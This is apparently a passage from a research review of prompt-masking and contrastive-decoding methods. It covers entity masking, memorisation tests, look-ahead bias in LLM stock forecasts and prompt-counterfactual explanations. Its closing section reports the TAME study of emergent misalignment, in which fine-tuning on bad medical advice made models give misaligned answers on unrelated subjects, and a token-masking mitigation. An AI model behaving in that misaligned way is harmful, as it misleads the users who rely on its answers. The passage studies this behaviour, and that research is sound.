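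Lee and colleagues saw something similar with Mistral 7B, which often answered in full sentences. Every contrastive method they tried shortened its answers. Contrasting the prompt with one containing an unrelated passage raised Mistral's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 63.1 to 71.8 even on unaltered passages, where there was usually no conflict to resolve. The same contrast lowered the other five models' scores, so Mistral's gain probably came mostly from giving shorter answers.

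The closest thing to a test with random candidates comes from Huang and Chen (2025), in *Delta*. They masked a random 70% of the input tokens and contrasted the result with the full prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B. Without sampling, exact match changed as follows:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with random masking |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v1.1 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| SQuAD v2 | 41.3 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA | 48.3 | 48.1 |
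| Natural Questions | 14.9 | 14.6 |

A contrast can thus help even when no one chooses a particular word, but it doesn't help on every test. The improvement on SQuAD v2 came entirely from questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the score rose from 23.6 to 38.2. The score on answerable questions fell from 59.1 to 57.5.

Huang and Chen also found gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions with sampling. Their method also discards outputs less than a tenth as probable as the top one, and this alone could explain much of the improvement. Masking 70% of a prompt usually hides something important, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when CoDA masks one irrelevant word.

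The preprint contains further evidence that contrast doesn't help everywhere. On five general benchmarks, including TriviaQA and the multiple-choice test MMLU, CoDA changed Llama 2 7B's scores by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. The published version omits the table with these results. The large gains therefore seem specific to tests in which the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned.

The 2024 paper gives some reason to doubt that the improvement depends on finding the right word. It can't settle the comparison directly, because its method removes every token in turn and uses no taggers. On questions about celebrities, three models were wrong 81–86% of the time, and the method's predictions of errors had F1 scores of 64–74%. If F1 here refers to detecting errors, always predicting an error would have scored 89–93%. The decoding method still reduced Llama 2 7B's error rate on these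 questions from 82.7% to 69.0%, so it apparently didn't need a good detector to improve the answers.

The researchers could have settled much of this by running CoDA with one randomly chosen word masked in each prompt as a control, and by recording which words the other strategies selected. If random words also scored around 41 on average, the choice of candidates would hardly matter on these tests. If they scored around 28, the taggers must somehow have led CoDA to useful words.

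### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the tagger comparison on newer models, but there is recent evidence on whether the choice of contrast matters. Lee and colleagues tested six models, including four sizes of Qwen3, on MemoTrap. The models had to finish a quote with a requested word, and the score depended only on the last word of the line.

| Prompt used for the contrast | Accuracy |
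|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | 66.0% |
| Instruction removed | 69.1% |
| Requested ending replaced with one from another example | 72.0% |
| Requested ending replaced with the memorised one | 72.7% |

Extra words before the quote's ending wouldn't necessarily lower the score, so the gains probably don't come mainly from form. The kind of contrast clearly matters, since replacing the decisive word helped about twice as much as removing the whole instruction. This supports careful selection. But all three contrasts hid the requested ending, so even this experiment has no condition that masks an irrelevant word.

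On NQ-Swap, contrasting two prompts can help even when neither hides the decisive name. Lee and colleagues left the passage in place and changed only the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Contrasting the original prompt with this one raised the average F1 score from 56.9 to 64.3. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one, which does remove the name, raised it only to 61.0. The contrasting prompt seems to help by making the model rely more on its memory, and masking the right name is one of several ways to do that.

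DeCoRe, a method from 2025, alters the model instead of the prompt. It contrasts the model with a copy in which the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt are masked. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) reports that this raised Llama 3 8B's exact match on NQ-Swap from 28.8 to 46.9. The gain of 18.1 points is almost the same as the 18.3 that CoDA achieved with sequential masking on Llama 2, although the models and prompts differ.

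These gains come with lower accuracy when the passage is wrong and the model's memory is right. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that case separately on four model families. Existing contrastive methods scored below 6% on exact match, because they push the model towards whatever the passage states. A method that selects at each step whether to favour the passage or the model's memory scored between 16% and 33%. CoDA should have the same weakness whenever it masks a false name in the passage, whether it found the name with a tagger or by trying every token.

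## How the choice changes conclusions about a model

In the direct comparison, masking single tokens and masking named entities improved a model's answers by about the same amount. But the choice can change the conclusions when the goal is to understand the model rather than improve its answers. If only names are masked, the most influential candidate will always be a name, even when the model relies mainly on other words. Masking every token in turn avoids this restriction, but some irrelevant tokens will seem important by chance.

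### Missed words and false alarms

An investigator can check a names-only study with little extra compute by masking some randomly chosen words that aren't names. If none of 30 such words scores as high as the top name, the investigator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the other words do. But the sample could still miss a single decisive word, such as a "not". If the prompt has 200 words that aren't names, a sample of 30 has only a 15% chance of including that word.

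A full sweep is most prone to false alarms when the investigator can't see the model's probabilities and has to estimate them from sampled replies. Suppose the model gives a certain answer 40% of the time, and the investigator samples 100 replies to each version of the prompt. Masking an irrelevant token will still seem to change that figure by more than 13.6 percentage points about 5% of the time. With 200 irrelevant tokens, a full sweep produces ten such false alarms on average. If seven of those tokens are names, masking only the names produces an average of 0.35.

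The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of candidates. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, but only larger changes then count as significant.

| | Seven names | All 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false alarms without correction | 0.35 | 10 |
| Change needed without correction | 13.6 points | 13.6 points |
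| Change needed with the Bonferroni correction | 18.6 points | 25.4 points |

The full sweep could detect changes as small as the names-only study can if the investigator sampled about 1.9 times as many replies per prompt. It would then need roughly 37,000 replies in total, compared with 800 for the names-only study, so the main obstacle is the cost of generating them rather than the statistics.

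Other corrections are less strict. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Holm correction, which gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but relaxes the threshold slightly after each finding that passes. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings, here to 10%. This correction suits a first search for candidates that the investigator will retest.

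False alarms also tend to come in clusters, because every score uses the same estimate for the unmasked prompt. If that estimate is ten points too high, about 46 of the 200 irrelevant tokens will pass the uncorrected test. Sampling many more replies to the unmasked prompt largely prevents this, and takes little extra compute because only one prompt needs the additional samples.

An investigator who can read the model's probabilities directly avoids sampling error, but a high score may still hold for only one wording of the prompt. The best protection is to search for influential words in some prompts and test them in others. Dehkordi and colleagues show what can go wrong without this step. They tested whether models could predict share prices from news, then looked for conditions under which trading on the predictions would have made money. Some conditions had Sharpe ratios (a measure of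 return relative to risk) as high as 6.8 in the data used for the search, but failed on later data.

Random controls also help. Dehkordi and colleagues compared each trading strategy with 100 strategies based on random signals. A masking study can similarly hide randomly chosen tokens, matched in number and length to the top candidates and replaced in the same way. If hiding random tokens often changes the answer as much as hiding the top candidates does, the scores probably reflect damage to the prompt.

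### Memorisation or reasoning

An investigator can test whether a model reasons from a document or recalls facts from its training by changing facts in the document and seeing whether accuracy falls. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme. The 14 types of entity it replaced include not only people, places and organisations but also dates, numbers, awards, laws and products. The replacements followed rules that kept each document coherent. For example, if an attack left nine people injured and five dead, the new figures still had to add up to the stated total.

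Each document has 12 questions and 10 invented versions. In one invented version, "Velanthor" is liberated in 1938 and the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" is set up in 1949. OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9 instead of 11 when asked how many years separate the two events.

The nine models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026. All nine scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions of reasoning questions when the answers changed along with the entities. When the answers stayed the same, the change in score ranged from −6.0 to +1.5 points, and only three models did clearly worse.

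For three models, Tighidet and colleagues also replaced the names and the values (dates and other numbers) separately. They used 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Names replaced | Values replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −3.8 (−6.7 to −0.8) | −0.6 (−3.3 to +2.1) | −4.6 (−7.7 to −1.5) |
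| OLMo 3 7B Think | −1.3 (−4.9 to +2.4) | −0.8 (−4.1 to +2.7) | −2.8 (−6.3 to +0.7) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −1.7 (−4.0 to +0.5) | −4.5 (−6.6 to −2.4) | −4.0 (−6.7 to −1.3) |

Researchers who replaced only names would have found a clear effect in OLMo Instruct but none in Qwen, and might have concluded that unfamiliar content doesn't affect Qwen's accuracy. Replacing only values (dates and numbers) would have led them to the reverse conclusion. The intervals for names overlap, so the two models may depend on names to a similar degree. But the first conclusion would still be wrong, because replacing values clearly lowered Qwen's accuracy.

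Replacing only some of the entities can lower accuracy slightly more than replacing all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of all questions correctly with the original documents, 91.9% with 80% of the entities replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Five of the six other models tested this way also recovered slightly as the share replaced approached 100%. The recoveries are all below one point, so they could be chance. If they are real, a likely reason is that a partly changed document contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by giving a real person an invented employer. Leave-one-out replacement produces this kind of document because it changes one entity and leaves the rest unchanged, so its scores may partly measure the contradiction.

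The reason accuracy falls is less clear. Only 1.0–3.2% of the models' wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the answer for the original document, which is good evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, where a model just repeats the answer it memorised. But this covers only mistakes on the invented versions, so the models could still have got some of the original questions right from memory.

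Unfamiliar names could also be harder to handle for reasons largely unrelated to reasoning. On questions that only require the model to find an answer stated in the text, accuracy fell in all nine models, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, when those answers changed. An invented name probably splits into more tokens than a famous one, which gives the model more chances to miscopy it. The MemoReason results therefore show that familiar content helps, but not that it helps with reasoning in particular.

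If familiarity came only from how often a name appeared in training, documents with common names should lose the most. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for OLMo 3 7B Think and found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). But they averaged the counts over all the names in a document, which could hide the influence of the one name a question depends on.

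### Forecasts from anonymised news

Researchers who test whether a model can predict share prices from old news have a related problem called look-ahead bias, because the model may have learned in training what happened next. A popular check is to hide the company's name. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They calculated the return from buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. Then they replaced the company's name and its main products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test.

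Hiding the company raised GPT-3.5's return on headlines from before its training data ended. If leaked knowledge had been helping the model, the return should have fallen. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), before trading costs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if hiding the company made no difference.

| Headlines | Company visible | Company hidden | p-value |
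|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, before the cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web, after the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Glasserman and Lin argue that general knowledge about a company distracted the model from the headline, and that this hurt the results more than any leaked knowledge helped. But the experiment measures only the net effect of the two, so it can't show how much knowledge leaked. It also assumes that the mask hid the company's identity. One headline said that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. Hiding "Allergan" left the buyer and the price, which would be enough for any model that had memorized the deal to identify the company.

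They first tried spaCy's entity tagger but rejected it because it often missed companies and removed important words from the headlines. Instead, they matched text against each company's official name. When the investigator already knows which name to hide, a simple search like this is probably safer than a tagger.

More recent studies confirm that hiding names often fails to hide the company. Wu and colleagues used spaCy to mask the entities in company conference calls, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, which firm each call came from. It named the correct firm 67% of the time. This fell to 9% when they had a language model do the masking instead and paraphrase any text that still revealed the firm or the date. Dehkordi and colleagues gave newer models masked news and a choice of four companies from the same sector. Commercial models picked the right one 62–74% of the time, compared with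 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company had.

A model can recognise a company without remembering its share price. The commercial model that was best at recognising companies did not forecast better when their names were restored. Similarly, in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a model named the exact month of an undated economic summary in 81% of queries, but further tests showed no sign that its forecasts drew on that knowledge. A study of this kind therefore needs to test both whether the model recognises the masked text and whether recognition affects the result.

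Masking works better when the input is mostly numbers. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models trade Chinese shares using only prices and figures derived from them, and replaced the tickers (the codes that identify shares), the dates, both or neither. When ten models tried to identify the anonymised shares, none was right more than 3.0% of the time.

In one check, a model that could see the tickers recommended buying more of a "defensive blue-chip", a description it could only have got from its training. With anonymous tickers and the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. Yet in a fuller simulation with research tools, hiding both tickers and dates only changed its median return from −2.1% to −1.8%. Someone who measured only returns would conclude that the names hardly mattered, even though the model's reasons suggest that they mattered a great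 deal.

A fall in accuracy after masking is just as hard to interpret as a rise. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each firm's credit rating was to fall, using only calls from after its training data ended. The model couldn't have memorised the outcomes, but masking still made its forecasts worse. With the original text, a rise of one standard deviation in the model's risk score was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. After spaCy masked the entities, this fell to 4.7 points. The mask had removed useful information. If all the documents come from the training period, it is easy to conclude that the mask removed leaked knowledge instead.

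A plan to lay off 10,000 people may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but masking the firm's name and the number makes the two announcements identical.

The type of entity mattered as well. Leaving only the numbers and dates unmasked brought the figure back up to 5.8 points, and so did leaving only people, organisations and nationalities. Leaving only places unmasked brought it up to just 4.9. An investigator who masked the entities from a tagger that returned places but not numbers would probably have concluded that those entities hardly mattered.

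Masking an entity also changed how the model used the rest of the text. Wu and colleagues asked it to rate ten risk factors and support each rating with a quotation. After masking, it often quoted a different passage, and even when it quoted the same one, it tended to rate the risk higher. They estimated that reading the same passages differently accounted for 59% of the lost accuracy with spaCy, and choosing different passages for 41%. A name's leave-one-out score can therefore include its effect on how the model reads the remaining words.

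Dates can influence a model's answer even when the prompt contains no names. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models the same economic statistics with either the real date or a false one, and told them not to use later information. With statistics from November 2008, during the financial crisis, every model's forecasts were lower when the date was real. With statistics from May 2021, the real date raised forecasts of economic growth. A study that masked only people, places and organisations would have missed this influence.

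Other researchers try to detect look-ahead bias without masking. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites evidence that masking fails to prevent recall and offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve small models, each trained only on text up to a different year between 2013 and 2024. In a test on news headlines, models trained on text from the outcome period had an advantage of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. This approach measures leaked knowledge more directly and avoids the choice of which words to hide. But it requires training new models, so it can't explain why an existing model gave a particular answer.

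### Words that trigger unwanted behaviour

Developers may also want to know which part of a prompt leads a model to write something toxic or politically slanted. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, search for the smallest sets of words or sentences whose removal stops the behaviour:

1. Run the prompt several times, score each output with a classifier, and combine the scores, for example by averaging them.
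2. If the result is above a chosen threshold, replace each word or sentence in turn with underscores and repeat the runs.
3. Record every word or sentence whose removal alone brings the result below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining ones, smallest first, and skip any that contain a combination already found.

Their introductory example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", which they gave to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Over 100 runs, the stories were negative on average. Without "horrible", the average became positive, although some stories were still negative. An entity tagger would find no named entities to mask in this prompt.

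Goethals and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B in three case studies. In the first, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier judged whether the articles leaned left or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles. The other two case studies were about toxicity and positive or negative sentiment. The search stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

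| Case | Unit masked | Runs per version | Average explanations found (Llama, OLMo) | Average units per explanation (Llama, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Word | 10 | 3.1, 4.8 | 1.1, 1.0 |
| Toxicity | Word | 100 | 5.0, 4.4 | 1.1, 1.2 |
| Sentiment | Sentence | 10 | 2.5, 2.4 | 2.2, 2.2 |

In the first two cases, masking a single word was usually enough to change the behaviour, and most prompts had several words that worked. Perhaps many words contributed to behaviour that was already close to the threshold. But some of the explanations could be false alarms, especially with only ten runs.

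Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and a word counts as an explanation if masking it brings that share below half. Masking an irrelevant word leaves the true rate at 60%, but if the model writes ten articles, there is a 17% chance that fewer than five will lean right. A headline with 12 irrelevant words would then have two false explanations on average. With 100 articles per masked word, it would have about 0.2.

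Testing for rare behaviour takes even more runs. If a prompt leads to toxic text 3% of the time and the goal is no toxic text, masking an irrelevant word will appear to succeed 74% of the time with ten runs and 5% with 100. Retesting each successful explanation with fresh samples would remove most of these false positives.

Goethals and colleagues suggest that someone looking for bias might mask only sensitive attributes and gendered pronouns. This would be faster, and it makes sense for testing whether those words cause bias, but it would not reveal bias that comes from an ordinary adjective or the phrasing of a request.

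Research on training data offers an analogy for what such a topical filter can miss. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow, flawed material, in this case bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. TAME scores each token in the training responses by how much the training raised its log-probability. It doesn't score prompt tokens, so its results don't show which words in a prompt drive an answer.

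In Llama, words that expressed unwarranted certainty or played down risks, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", made up 5.3% of the tokens but 12.9% of the total score among the top 1% of tokens. Medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens and only 0.44% of that score. Someone who examined only medical vocabulary would have missed most of the words that the training had affected most.

Masud and Parvez then trained new small models on the same text but left the top-scoring 40% of response tokens out of the training error. The tokens stayed in the text, but the models did not learn to produce them. As a control, they left out a random 40% instead. The table gives the share of answers to non-medical questions that were misaligned.

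| Tokens ignored in training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random control shows that ignoring 40% of the tokens isn't enough on its own to produce the effect. But the original model also tended to assign low probability to the top-scoring tokens, so ignoring them removed more of the training signal than ignoring random ones did. A fairer control would ignore tokens with similarly low probabilities. Each result also comes from a single training run.

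The explanation based on certainty is less well supported than the effect of the mask. When Masud and Parvez compared only words that were about equally hard to predict, expressions of certainty still stood out in Llama but mostly not in Qwen. Those words may therefore have scored highly in Qwen mainly because they were hard to predict.
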